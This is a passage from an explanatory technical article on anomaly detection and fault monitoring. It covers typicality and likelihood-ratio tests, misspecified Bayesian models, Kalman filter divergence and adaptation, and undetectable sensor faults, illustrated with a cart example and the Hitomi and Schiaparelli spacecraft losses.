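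Cruder errors in a model can have a similar effect. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives the example of a Gaussian that peaks at a value the data almost never take. The single rule of motion that made a half-speed cart look normal was wrong in much the same way.

### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

To apply the typicality test to a neural network, Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy from the average surprise of the training data. They then draw many random batches from held-out normal data to measure how much a batch's average surprise usually differs from this estimate. The test assumes that observations in a batch are independent and that anomalies have a different average surprise from normal data. It cannot detect anomalies that fall within the model's typical set, however much data is available.

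A likelihood ratio divides the density under the model of normal by the density under a background model. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) developed a version for DNA from bacteria. The network predicted each letter of a sequence from the letters before it, but its density barely distinguished unfamiliar bacteria from familiar ones (an AUC of 0.63). The density depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium is unfamiliar.

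To remove this influence, Ren and colleagues trained a second network on sequences in which they had replaced some letters at random, usually 10% to 20%. The replacements destroy distinctive patterns but preserve general features, which then cancel in the ratio of the two networks' probabilities. This assumes that both networks model the general features equally well and that those features are independent of the distinctive patterns. The method also requires choosing a replacement rate, which Ren and colleagues did using real or simulated anomalies.

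Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the new data also cancels, on average, because it affects both densities equally. The ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates either. Suppose a faulty cart is equally likely to travel at any speed between 0.5 and 2 m/s. A speed of 0.5 m/s is then 2.2 times as probable from a healthy cart as from a faulty one, whether the engineer records speed or time per metre.

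But, like Bayes factor surprise, the ratio depends on what the engineer assumes about faults. If a faulty cart is equally likely to take any time per metre, the same journey is only 0.54 times as probable from a healthy cart as from a faulty one. The engineer therefore has to describe the anomalies instead of choosing coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh still prefer ratios because ratios make this assumption explicit.

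Wang and colleagues compared several tests on images. Their likelihood ratio used a standard image compressor as the background model, and their correlation test applied the Box–Pierce statistic to a network's errors in predicting each pixel. The table shows AUC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a more varied collection of photographs:

| Test | CIFAR-10 model, faces | CIFAR-10 model, house numbers | TinyImageNet model, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet model, house numbers |
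|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Density too low or too high | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correlated errors | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

No test was best in every case. The two-sided test greatly improved detection of house numbers but worsened detection of faces. Only the correlation test scored at least 0.6 in every case, which suggests that the networks' errors contain information missing from the density.

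The paradox can occur without a neural network. When Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, its density had an AUC of 0.02 for detecting house numbers. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, notes that an anomaly can receive too high a density if it lies closer to the peak along directions where normal data hardly vary. The difference between neighbouring pixels is probably one such direction, since it is usually small in photographs and even smaller in smooth, simple images.

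Typicality is particularly weak for single observations, because the theory behind it concerns long sequences. *LACToS* (Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a small patch of an image as a sequence of pixels. A diffusion model generates plausible versions of the patch, and the test checks whether the real pixels are typical of them. The method located tumours in medical scans and weapons in X-rayed baggage, and its performance varied less between applications than that of earlier methods. However, it assumes that the pixels in a patch are independent once the surroundings are known. This can only be roughly true, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *SCOPED* (2025) uses a measure that is also based on typicality but takes less computation, and it detected both unfamiliar images and changed conditions in reinforcement learning.

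### Does predicting the next reading help?

The paradox remains when a model predicts each reading from earlier ones. PixelCNN, one of the networks in the 2018 study, predicts each pixel from earlier pixels, and Ren and colleagues' network predicted each DNA base from earlier bases. The density of a whole sequence is the product of its predictive densities, so a long run of easily predicted values still gets a very high density.

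*Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga, 2026) reports the same weakness in a model of time series. The model, a normalizing flow, uses a window of past readings to convert each new reading into a hidden value, which should follow a simple linear rule in normal operation. The differences from that rule correspond to the cart's normalized innovations. In an artificial recording with three altered stretches, the density score detected only one. A test of whether the differences in a 64-step window followed a standard Gaussian detected all three.

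However, the density score did better than the windowed test on 1,080 recordings from a public benchmark. On single-channel recordings, its average score, based on precision and recall, was 0.41, against 0.34 for the windowed test. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that many of the real anomalies were brief spikes, which have low density but little effect on a long window. A monitor therefore benefits from using both tests.

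The number of dimensions also matters. The table shows how often a standard Gaussian produces a squared length of less than half its average:

| Dimensions | Share of samples below half the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.0007% |

With one sensor, a reading that exactly matches the prediction is normal. About 8% of healthy innovations lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, more than in any other interval of the same width. A lower limit on single readings would therefore flag the most common values. A lower limit is useful when the monitor adds up many readings or has many sensors.

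Results on tabular data are also reassuring for monitors with few sensors. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Scoring anomalies by the flow's density gave an average AUC of 0.86, the highest of 14 methods, and the AUC was below 0.5 on only one dataset. The typicality test did worse than density overall.

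Kim and colleagues attribute this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns. Reducing the dimensions of images was not enough on its own. When they compressed images from CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10, from 1,024 components to 30, the AUC for house numbers rose from 0.08 to 0.35, still worse than guessing.

These datasets are not time series, but a Kalman filter's innovations have similar advantages. Each step has only one innovation per sensor value, and a correct filter has already removed the correlations over time. An upper limit on single readings and upper and lower limits on windows of readings, together with tests of the mean and correlation, should handle most cases of the paradox.

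Camera images are much more exposed to this problem. Suppose something covers the lens of a robot whose world model predicts 64-by-64-pixel colour images. The first black frame produces a large error. After a few frames, the model may start predicting black from its memory, and black is easier to predict than an ordinary scene. The error could then fall below its normal level, and a monitor with only an upper limit would stop raising the alarm.

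A lower limit could catch this, but engineers can't calculate it from the number of pixels. If the 12,288 pixel errors were independent, the sum of their squares, each divided by its expected variance, would average 12,288 with a standard deviation of only 157. Errors just 2% smaller than usual would put the total about three standard deviations below average. Real pixel errors rise and fall together, for instance when the light changes, so totals from normal runs vary far more than they would if the errors were independent. Engineers therefore have to set both limits using held-out normal runs.

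## What happens when the model of normal is wrong or goes out of date?

Limits set from normal runs are useful only while later runs resemble those runs. Worn wheels or a wet floor can make later runs differ. The designer may also have chosen a misspecified model, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. A misspecified model still learns from its data and can become very confident, which makes the problem easy to miss.

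### Noise, unknown parameters and missing possibilities

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by Gansch and Adee, illustrates three types of uncertainty with a universe of two planets. A statistical model gives only the probability of finding a planet in a region, so the planet's exact position remains uncertain (aleatory uncertainty, or noise). The probabilities are themselves estimates, which improve with every observation (epistemic uncertainty, here about parameters). If there is a third planet that nobody knows about, the model is wrong in a way that its own probabilities do not reflect (ontological uncertainty, or a missing possibility), and someone has to write a new model.

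Bayesian updating reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters, but it cannot remove noise or add a possibility that the model lacks. Suppose the cart's wheels slip on half of all steps. The slip rate is a parameter, and updating can estimate it to within about 5 percentage points after 100 steps and half a point after 10,000. Whether the wheels slip on the next step is noise, and it remains just as hard to predict. If the wheels slip only where there is oil on the floor, updating a model with one slip rate for the whole track will give a very precise average rate but will not reveal where the oil is.

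Gansch and Adee doubt that a system can handle possibilities missing from its model by itself, because its designers can build in only what they know. They prefer to observe systems in use and revise the models. They accept that the boundary between an inaccurate model and an incomplete one is blurred, and suggest telling them apart by how surprising the new behaviour is.

### Certainty about the wrong candidate

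Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates in the model, even if all of them are wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, as data accumulate, this probability settles on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, or on several candidates if they tie. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this result to much more flexible models and calculated how quickly the probability concentrates. Their theorem applies even if the closest candidate is a poor one, but it requires independent observations, a class of models that is not too complex, and enough initial probability near that candidate.

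Suppose the cart slips on half of all steps because the floor is dusty, but its model allows only a dry floor with a slip rate of 0.3 or a wet floor with a rate of 0.8. The truth has a divergence of 0.087 from the dry floor and 0.223 from the wet one. On average, each step therefore adds 0.136 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the dry floor. If the two start out equally probable, the odds after 50 slips in 100 steps are:

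(0.3/0.8)⁵⁰ × (0.7/0.2)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1

The model now assigns a probability of almost 1 to the floor being dry. It predicts about 30 slips in the next 100 steps, but there will be about 50.

A predictive check shows that neither candidate fits the data. A floor with a slip rate of 0.3 would produce 50 or more slips in 100 steps only about once in 45,000 runs, and a wet floor would produce 50 or fewer only about once in 50 billion runs. The odds don't show this because they compare the two candidates only with each other.

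Beliefs may also never settle, as in an example given by Berk. On the cart, this would happen if the two permitted rates were 0.3 and 0.7, which are equally far from the true rate of 0.5. Each slip multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each step without a slip divides them by the same amount, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 10,000 steps, there is a 96% chance that the model assigns more than 99% probability to one of the two rates. Which rate that is depends on chance, and the model may later assign equally high probability to the other.

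*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* mentions another possible sign that every candidate is wrong. If an analyst fits a weighted mixture of the candidates, the best fit may give weight to more than one of them. For the dusty floor, a weight of 60% on the rate of 0.3 and 40% on the rate of 0.8 produces exactly the right rate, 0.5. But fitting mixtures can be difficult, both statistically and computationally.

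A wrong model can still give some correct results. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a model that assumes Gaussian errors can learn the right average relation between two quantities even when the errors aren't Gaussian. This is more reassuring for tracking than for alarms, which depend on how often extreme values occur. If the cart's innovations follow a Laplace distribution with the same variance as the assumed Gaussian, extreme values are more common, and a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of healthy readings would flag nearly 1%.

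### Giving the data less weight

The theorems showing that beliefs settle on the closest candidate require stricter conditions than the corresponding theorems for correct models. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple case in which beliefs moved towards worse and worse candidates. They simulated data by tossing a coin for each point. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both zero. The candidates included the right curve, the flat line y = 0, but they all wrongly assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere.

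In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, Bayesian updating gave most of the probability to increasingly complicated curves as the number of points grew, and these curves predicted y badly. The points at zero caused the problem, although they lay exactly on the right line. If complicated curves agree near zero and disagree elsewhere, a mixture of them can imitate unequal noise and assign high probability to the data, even though the individual curves are poor. With equal noise everywhere, ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well. A robot that spends half its time parked might record similar data, but Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same problem.

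Their remedy is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

new belief ∝ old belief × (likelihood)^η

Ordinary Bayesian updating has η = 1, and nothing is learned if η = 0. Their method for choosing η, SafeBayes, works as follows:

1. Choose several values of η between 0 and 1.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each observation, draw one candidate at random from the current beliefs and calculate the average Shannon surprise that such a candidate would give.
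3. Add up the surprise and keep the η with the lowest total.

Scoring a single randomly drawn candidate penalizes beliefs that predict well only when the candidates' predictions are averaged. In one example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate η of about 0.4 and found nearly the right curve. Across the experiments, it greatly outperformed ordinary Bayesian updating when the model was wrong and did about as well when the model was right.

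This remedy would not help with the dusty floor. With η = 0.4, the odds in favour of a dry floor after 100 steps are 230 to 1 instead of 800,000 to 1, but they reach 800,000 to 1 after 250 steps. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove more generally that once there are enough data for beliefs to concentrate on one candidate, changing η has almost no effect on the predictions, whether or not the model is correct. This is compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's result because the beliefs did not concentrate in the coin-toss data.

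The model's predictions matter most for a monitor. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that giving the data less weight is not enough to correct the probabilities a wrong model assigns. They mention a proposal to also flatten the predictive distribution by raising it to a power less than one. For a Gaussian prediction, a power of one quarter makes the variance four times as large.

### Wrong noise variances

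The variance of the prediction directly determines the false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when NIS exceeds 3.84, which should flag 5% of healthy readings. The true variance of the cart's innovations is 0.10, but the engineer may have assumed a different value:

| Assumed variance | Alarm when the innovation exceeds | Healthy readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.31 m | 33% |
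| 0.10 | 0.62 m | 5% |
| 0.40 | 1.24 m | 0.009% |

If the true variance is four times the assumed variance, about a third of normal steps trigger an alarm. If the model instead assumes four times the true variance, the 12.0 m reading has an NIS of 2.5 rather than 10 and passes as normal.

An engineer who checks only how accurately the filter tracks the cart would not notice either mistake. If the engineer makes both the movement variance q and the sensor variance r four times too large, P⁻ and S also become four times too large. The gain K is P⁻/S, so it stays at 0.5 and the filter produces the same position estimates.

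An underestimated variance is at least conspicuous because it causes so many alarms. An overestimated one makes the monitor quiet, which looks like good news. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, shows that a predictive check can have the same blind spot. Le analysed a check that another research group had proposed for choosing η. In a linear Gaussian model with a fixed noise variance σ² and no prior preference among the other parameters, the check's p-value is:

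P(χ²ₙ > RSS/σ²)

Here n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared differences between the data and the fitted line, and χ²ₙ is a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom. As n grows, the p-value approaches 0 if the assumed variance is too small and 1 if it is too large. Since only low p-values count as a sign of trouble, a model that assumes too much noise passes the check. The formula doesn't contain η, so the check can't help choose it.

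Le then let the model estimate the variance from the same data, again with no strong prior information. The p-value now depended only on the number of observations, the number of parameters and η, so it was the same for Gaussian data as for data with many extreme values. In simulations, using the check to choose η produced prediction intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as necessary. Intervals meant to contain 90% of new observations contained 97% to 99%.

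A monitor can make a similar mistake if it normalizes the innovations in each run by the variance measured in that same run, because the average NIS is then close to 1 however noisy the sensor has become. The variance has to come from other runs. A lower limit on the windowed sum of NIS can then detect when that variance is an overestimate.

### Filter divergence

In filter divergence, the error in the estimate keeps growing while the variance computed by the filter stays small. A typical cause is assuming too little movement noise. The filter then gives its predictions so much weight that new readings hardly affect the estimate.

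Suppose the cart is on a much longer straight track, and the engineer assumes that it moves exactly as commanded, so q = 0. The sensor variance r is still 0.05. With no movement noise, the variance P never increases between readings, and each reading reduces it. If P starts at 0.025, the gain at step n is 1/(n + 2), so it falls from a third on the first step to about 1% after 100 steps.

If the wheels slip throughout and the cart covers only 0.9 m for every metre commanded, the filter predicts 0.1 m too much on each step and corrects a smaller fraction of the error each time. After 100 steps, its estimate is on average about 5 m ahead of the cart, but its calculated standard deviation is only 2.2 cm. With the original q of 0.025, the gain would stay at 0.5 and the error would level off at 0.1 m. Engineers can therefore guard against divergence by keeping q above some minimum, even for a machine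 that seems to move perfectly.

NIS would reveal this divergence, since an innovation of 5 m is more than 20 times the sensor's error of about 22 cm. But a filter that rejects readings with an NIS above 10 would begin to reject typical readings after about 13 steps. With q = 0, its variance wouldn't grow while it rejected them, so the gate would never widen enough to accept them again. The filter would then base its estimates on commands alone.

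Recent experimental evidence on divergence is limited. In *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system derived from a model of air currents. When the filters started with wrong parameters and the system then changed, the unscented Kalman filter often diverged, so they left it out of those results. They attribute the divergence to the severe mismatch between the model and the system. However, the filter had also done badly with the correct model, where its mean squared error at one noise level was nearly a million times that of the extended Kalman filter. Its design or tuning may therefore have contributed to the divergence.

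### When normal conditions change

A correct model can become wrong when the system or its operating conditions change. Suppose engineers fit the cart with larger tyres, so that it covers 1.02 m for every metre commanded. Its innovations now average 4 cm instead of zero. A test of the mean over 1,000 steps would usually raise an alarm, and would keep doing so until the model was updated, although nothing is wrong with the cart. AWARE's developers expected the same difficulty if their crane monitor was moved to new conditions.

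One response is to keep updating the model. *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues, 2021) describes a general dilemma between adapting to new information and retaining old knowledge. In a monitor, adapting too much can also hide a fault.

Suppose the monitor keeps a running average of the distance covered per step and gives each new step a weight of 1%. It adjusts to the new tyres within a few minutes, but it also adjusts to gradual wear. If the cart has its original tyres and they wear down so that the distance covered falls from 1 m by 0.01 mm per step, then after 10,000 steps, or just under three hours, the cart covers only 0.9 m per metre commanded. CUSUM detected the same slip in about 25 steps when it began suddenly. Here the running average is never more than about 1 mm behind, so the innovations average only about 2 mm. That is too small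 to distinguish from chance, because even an average over all 10,000 steps would typically vary by 3 mm through chance alone.

A longer memory, with a weight of 0.01% per step, would make the wear easy to detect because the running average would be about 6 cm out by the end. However, the new tyres would then cause false alarms for hours. The length of the memory separates fast changes from slow ones, but either kind can be a fault or harmless.

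*Meets Expectations*, by Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, gives an example in which no choice of memory would help. Scratches on an automated vehicle's camera lens make pedestrians harder to detect. If the lens deteriorates as the weather improves with the season, the better visibility can hide the damage. Suppose a camera detects 80% of pedestrians at 20 m in winter and should detect 90% in summer, but the scratches lower the summer rate by 10 percentage points. The detection rate stays at 80%, so a monitor that compares this month with last month finds no change.

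Borth and colleagues address this by including the weather in the model. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. It connects rain and fog, lens scratches, image contrast, electronic noise and the neural network that detects pedestrians. With clear weather as an input, the monitor's expected detection rate is 90%, or 180 of 200 pedestrians. Detecting only 160 would be 4.7 standard deviations below that.

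The vehicle has no true pedestrian count to compare with its detections. Borth and colleagues therefore suggest using later detections to check earlier ones. If the camera detects someone at 10 m, the system can determine whether it should already have detected that person at 20 m. They also suggest comparing the vehicle with others in its fleet. If the whole fleet detects fewer pedestrians, the streets have probably changed, but if only one vehicle does, its camera is the more likely cause.

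In one worked example, the detection rate was too low although the rain was within acceptable limits, the lens had no serious scratches and the neural network was known to cope with low contrast. The Bayesian network inferred that more than 53% of the images had too much noise for their contrast. The article illustrates this kind of reasoning but does not report detection or false-alarm rates. The method also works only for causes that the designers have included. If they leave out dirt on the windscreen, the Bayesian network will attribute its effects to another cause.

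### Forgetting, adaptive filters and change detection

Adaptive systems use several methods, which respond differently to a reading far from the prediction. The simplest is forgetting, which weakens the old belief by the same amount before every update. In the version that Shinohara and colleagues tested, a forgetting strength of 0.1 means the estimate eventually settles into moving 10% of the way towards each new reading. After a sudden change, it then needs 22 readings to cover 90% of the distance. With a strength of 0.5 it needs only four, but it also moves halfway towards any absurd reading.

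An adaptive filter changes its noise variances according to the innovations it observes. The Sage–Husa filter, which dates from 1969, can update the movement variance like this:

new q = (1 − α)q + α(K²ν² + new P − old P)

Here α sets how fast q adapts. For the healthy cart, P is constant and K²ν² averages 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, so q stays at about its correct value. With α = 0.1, the reading of 12.0 m would raise q to 0.0475. The next one-metre innovation would then have an NIS of 8.2 instead of 10.

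This can be useful for tracking, but it undermines the NIS test. When the wheels start to slip by 0.1 m per step, the squared innovations increase and the filter raises q until it equals the average of K²ν², at about 0.048 for this cart. The average of ν² then equals S, so the average NIS returns to 1. The larger q accounts for a consistent loss of distance as if it were random movement. The innovations still average −0.16 m, so a test of the mean would detect the slip, but the windowed sum of NIS would be close to normal.

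Change detection keeps the ordinary model until there is evidence that something has changed. One model in simulations by Shinohara and colleagues allowed for each reading to be ordinary noise, a lasting change or a brief outlier, and was given the frequency of each. Changes and outliers were equally common and produced the same range of readings, so the first extreme reading could not show which had occurred. The model's estimate therefore moved about halfway towards that reading, which made it more accurate after a real change but less accurate after an outlier.

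When changes and outliers each occurred on 1% of steps, the proposed method, which waits for a second reading, relaxed its assumptions on the step after 66% of the changes and 12% of the outliers. The Sage–Husa filter also came to respond differently to changes and outliers, but even at its fastest setting the difference peaked after four steps instead of one. At the 1% rate, the proposed method had a lower overall error than any setting of the Sage–Husa filter or simple forgetting. When changes and outliers each occurred on 5% of steps, some settings of both alternatives did better. A model given the event rates had the lowest overall error throughout, but this information is rarely available to a real system.

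Zhang and colleagues use change detection to decide when a neural network should learn. Their system builds on KalmanNet, a network that calculates the Kalman gain. A second network uses the size of recent innovations to score how unreliable the filter has become. The system adjusts KalmanNet only when this score passes a threshold. The adjustment is meant to reduce KalmanNet's squared innovations, and it is larger when the score is higher.

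They tested it on the recorded path of a real ground robot, with simulated position readings. Halfway through each test, the variance of the sensor noise rose 500-fold without warning. The table shows the mean squared error, which combines errors in position and speed:

| Filter | Mean squared error | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the old noise variance | 0.38 | 0 |
| KalmanNet, fixed | 8.2 | 0 |
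| KalmanNet, updated at every step | 0.77 | 22,200 |
| KalmanNet, updated after detected changes | 0.09 | 10,705 |

Updating the network constantly worked much better than leaving it fixed, but worse than an ordinary Kalman filter that did not adapt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that updating on every reading, useful or not, made the network's parameters drift. Updating only after detected changes gave the lowest error and needed about half as many updates as constant updating. In their linear simulations, though, Kalman filters given the correct new parameters did better.

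Each run in these results contained only one change, and the detector had been trained on examples of the same kinds of change it was tested on. Zhang and colleagues also warn that it may react late, or not at all, to a drift that unfolds over a much longer period than its window of recent innovations covers. The slowly wearing tyres would be such a case.

The robot experiment also shows how the aims of tracking and monitoring differ. The adaptive system handled a 500-fold rise in a sensor's noise variance well, but such a sensor is probably broken, and an operator would want to know about it. A monitor should therefore report when a model has adapted, and by how much.

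It also needs a limit on the total adaptation, based on the system's requirements. Suppose the cart must cover at least 0.97 m for every metre commanded if it is to reach its loading point reliably. As the original tyres wear, the running average falls from 1 m to below that limit after about 3,100 steps. The monitor can then raise an alarm, even though none of the innovations was unusual.

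## Can a system check itself with the same sensors and estimates it acts on?

A limit on the distance covered per commanded metre can reveal worn tyres, but it cannot reveal a constant error in the position sensor. If every reading is 0.30 m too high, the distance between any two readings is still correct. The cart steers using the same sensor that the monitor uses to check it, so the error affects both.

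### How an offset disappears

Suppose the cart's only position sensor suddenly starts to read 0.30 m too high. With its gain of 0.5, the Kalman filter absorbs half of the remaining offset at each reading:

| Readings since the offset began | Average innovation | Average error in the estimate after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| 2 | 0.15 m | 0.225 m |
| 3 | 0.075 m | 0.26 m |
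| 5 | 0.019 m | 0.29 m |
| 10 | 0.0006 m | 0.30 m |

The filter's model has no term for a sensor offset, so the filter can only treat the change as real movement. When the cart next drives to its loading point at 15 m, it stops at 14.70 m with an estimated position of 15.00 m. If it has to stop within 10 cm of that point, every stop now fails, but the innovations look normal.

Almost all the evidence of the fault is in the first few readings, which together raise the expected total of the NIS values by 1.2. Slipping wheels add that much every three steps for as long as they slip. Even a test designed for an offset of exactly this size and start time would detect it only about 11% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A jump of 3 m would be obvious at first, but an offset that grew slowly, or was there from the start, might never produce a large innovation.

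### Which faults can the readings reveal?

A better statistic would not solve this problem. A cart at 14.70 m with the offset produces each possible reading with the same probability as a healthy cart at 15.00 m. The sudden start of the offset looks like a healthy cart that moved 0.30 m too far in one step, and healthy movement errors are at least that large about once in 17 steps. Any alarm rule has only the readings and commands to work with, so:

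P(alarm | fault) = P(alarm | normal behaviour that gives the same readings)

A fault whose effect on the readings matches some normal behaviour is undetectable from those readings, whether the monitor uses an NIS test, a Bayes factor or a neural network. Engineers can lower the threshold, but the monitor will then flag the matching normal behaviour just as often as the fault. Deliberately falsified readings can also match normal behaviour and be undetectable in the same way.

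Control engineers define detectability by what any monitor could achieve. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) defines a fault as detectable if some filter exists whose output responds to it, whatever the commands and disturbances. It also defines a stricter condition, strong detectability, for persistent faults. The cart's offset meets the basic condition because its onset disturbs the innovations, but a constant offset leaves no lasting response.

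Detectability also depends on what the system is doing. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, measure it by comparing the readings expected under the true fault with those expected under each wrong explanation. They square the difference, divide it by the innovation variance, average it over a window of time and take the lowest result. If that is zero, at least one wrong explanation fits as well as the true one. For a cart whose wheels lose 10% of each movement, the scaled squared difference from a healthy cart settles at 0.4 per step when the cart moves 1 m at a time, and is zero when it is parked.

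For a system to detect a fault, the fault's effect must also reach a sensor. *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020) proves that, in networks of simple linked units, a broken link is generally detectable only if a path leads from one of its ends to a sensor. The cart's broken emergency brake has no such path until something applies the brake.

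### How Hitomi started to rotate

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite, broke up on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. Its sensors could have revealed what was going wrong, but its software rejected or ignored their readings. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA), reconstructs the events from telemetry and simulations.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes and its orientation with a star tracker, a camera that recognises stars. Gyroscopes respond quickly, but each has a small bias, so an orientation calculated from their readings alone gradually drifts. A Kalman filter compared that orientation with the star tracker's, estimated the bias and subtracted it.

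The satellite was due to finish turning towards a new target at 03:22 Japanese time. The Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 04:00. At about 04:10 the tracker began to follow stars again and the software reset the filter. Engineers had set a high gain for the period after a reset, so that the orientation would settle quickly and leave more time for observations. The high gain made the bias estimate jump after each reset, but further star-tracker readings had always brought it back down before. This time the tracker soon lost its stars, probably because its settings left too few bright ones to use, and the bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour.

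The satellite was not rotating, so its gyroscopes read approximately zero. The software subtracted the wrong bias:

calculated rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated bias = 0 − 21.7 = −21.7 degrees an hour

To cancel this false rotation, the control system changed the speed of the reaction wheels, which are wheels inside the satellite that turn it one way when they accelerate the other way. This made Hitomi actually rotate, at 21.7 degrees an hour. The gyroscopes measured the rotation correctly, but the software subtracted the bias and got zero, so it estimated that the satellite was still.

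The star tracker was following stars again by about 04:14. In those four minutes the satellite had turned about 1.4 degrees, and the software rejected the tracker's readings whenever the two orientations differed by more than 1 degree. The rule existed because star trackers occasionally produce bad readings and gyroscopes are accurate over short periods. But it had no time limit, even though the tracker could supply four readings a second and thousands of bad readings in a row could not be noise. The satellite transmitted a count of the missed updates, but JAXA found that the project had not properly communicated what operators should do about it.

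### Why the Sun alarm stayed silent

Hitomi's attitude alarm used the Sun's direction as calculated from the spacecraft's estimated orientation, instead of the direction measured by its Sun sensor. The project chose this because the sensor was accurate only within 20 degrees, while normal observations could put the Sun up to 30 degrees off. An alarm based on the sensor might have interrupted observations for no reason.

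That alarm could not detect an error in the estimate. The controller kept the estimated orientation on target, as designed, so the calculated Sun angle stayed normal while the real one grew. By the last contact, which ended at 10:04, the real angle was about 123 degrees.

The project had also considered an alarm for when the Sun left the sensor's wider field of view, at 41 degrees. Even if the Sun had started 30 degrees off on the far side, a 71-degree turn would have moved it past that limit. At 21.7 degrees an hour, that turn would have taken about 3.3 hours, so the alarm should have come roughly three hours before the break-up.

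Other evidence came from the 05:49 contact, when Hitomi had turned about 36 degrees and telemetry showed reduced power and unusual temperatures. But the team had scheduled the manoeuvre for the end of a contact with its main station, and planned only distance measurements for the overseas contacts that followed. Nobody checked whether the manoeuvre had left the satellite in the right orientation.

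Hitomi was rotating only about once every 17 hours, which would not have torn it apart by itself. Because the estimated orientation was wrong, the magnetic devices that normally slow the reaction wheels did not work properly, and the wheels' momentum rose until it reached its limit shortly after the last contact. The check on this limit did not depend on the estimated orientation, and it switched Hitomi to a safe mode that uses thrusters and the Sun sensor to turn the solar panels towards the Sun.

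The thrusters had a separate fault, which had been dormant for almost four weeks. On 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom, operators uploaded new thruster settings. An employee of a support company had entered some values with the wrong sign, and nobody had tested them in the simulator. In JAXA's simulations, thrusters with these settings made the satellite spin faster and faster. JAXA estimates that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second. The estimation error started the accident, but the thruster settings made it a total loss, because with correct settings the safe mode should have stopped the rotation and found the Sun.

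### Schiaparelli's altitude below ground

Seven months later, the European Space Agency lost its Mars lander Schiaparelli after a brief sensor problem left a lasting error in the lander's estimated orientation. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of the agency's inquiry, describes how it happened.

When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor reported its maximum value and set a flag showing that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is almost upside down. The project team believed that the flag would stay set for only 15 milliseconds each time, in which case the landing would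 probably have succeeded.

The lander's radar then measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis. To convert this distance to an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle between that axis and the vertical:

altitude = distance × cos(angle)

ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) confirms that the radar worked correctly. But the cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a measured distance of 4 km would give an altitude of −3.9 km.

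Schiaparelli had a check for this kind of contradiction, which compared the radar with the rotation and acceleration sensors. They disagreed for more than five seconds, but the software then used the radar anyway because landing without it was impossible. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault, so the software never checked whether the estimated orientation was wrong.

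Because the estimated altitude was below ground, the software released the parachute and started the thrusters. It was programmed to stop the thrusters when the lander's energy fell below a limit, and the large negative altitude made the calculated energy negative too. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

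Hitomi's software rejected correct sensor readings because they disagreed with a wrong estimate, while Schiaparelli's accepted correct readings and combined them with a wrong estimate. In both cases a comparison revealed the disagreement, but the designers' rule for resolving it favoured the estimate.

### Independent sensors

A second position sensor would reveal the cart's offset. If each sensor has an error variance of 0.05, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 0.32 m on a single step. An offset of 0.30 m is therefore hard to detect from a single step, but it persists because the filter cannot move its estimate to match both sensors. After 20 steps, the average difference is more than four standard deviations from zero.

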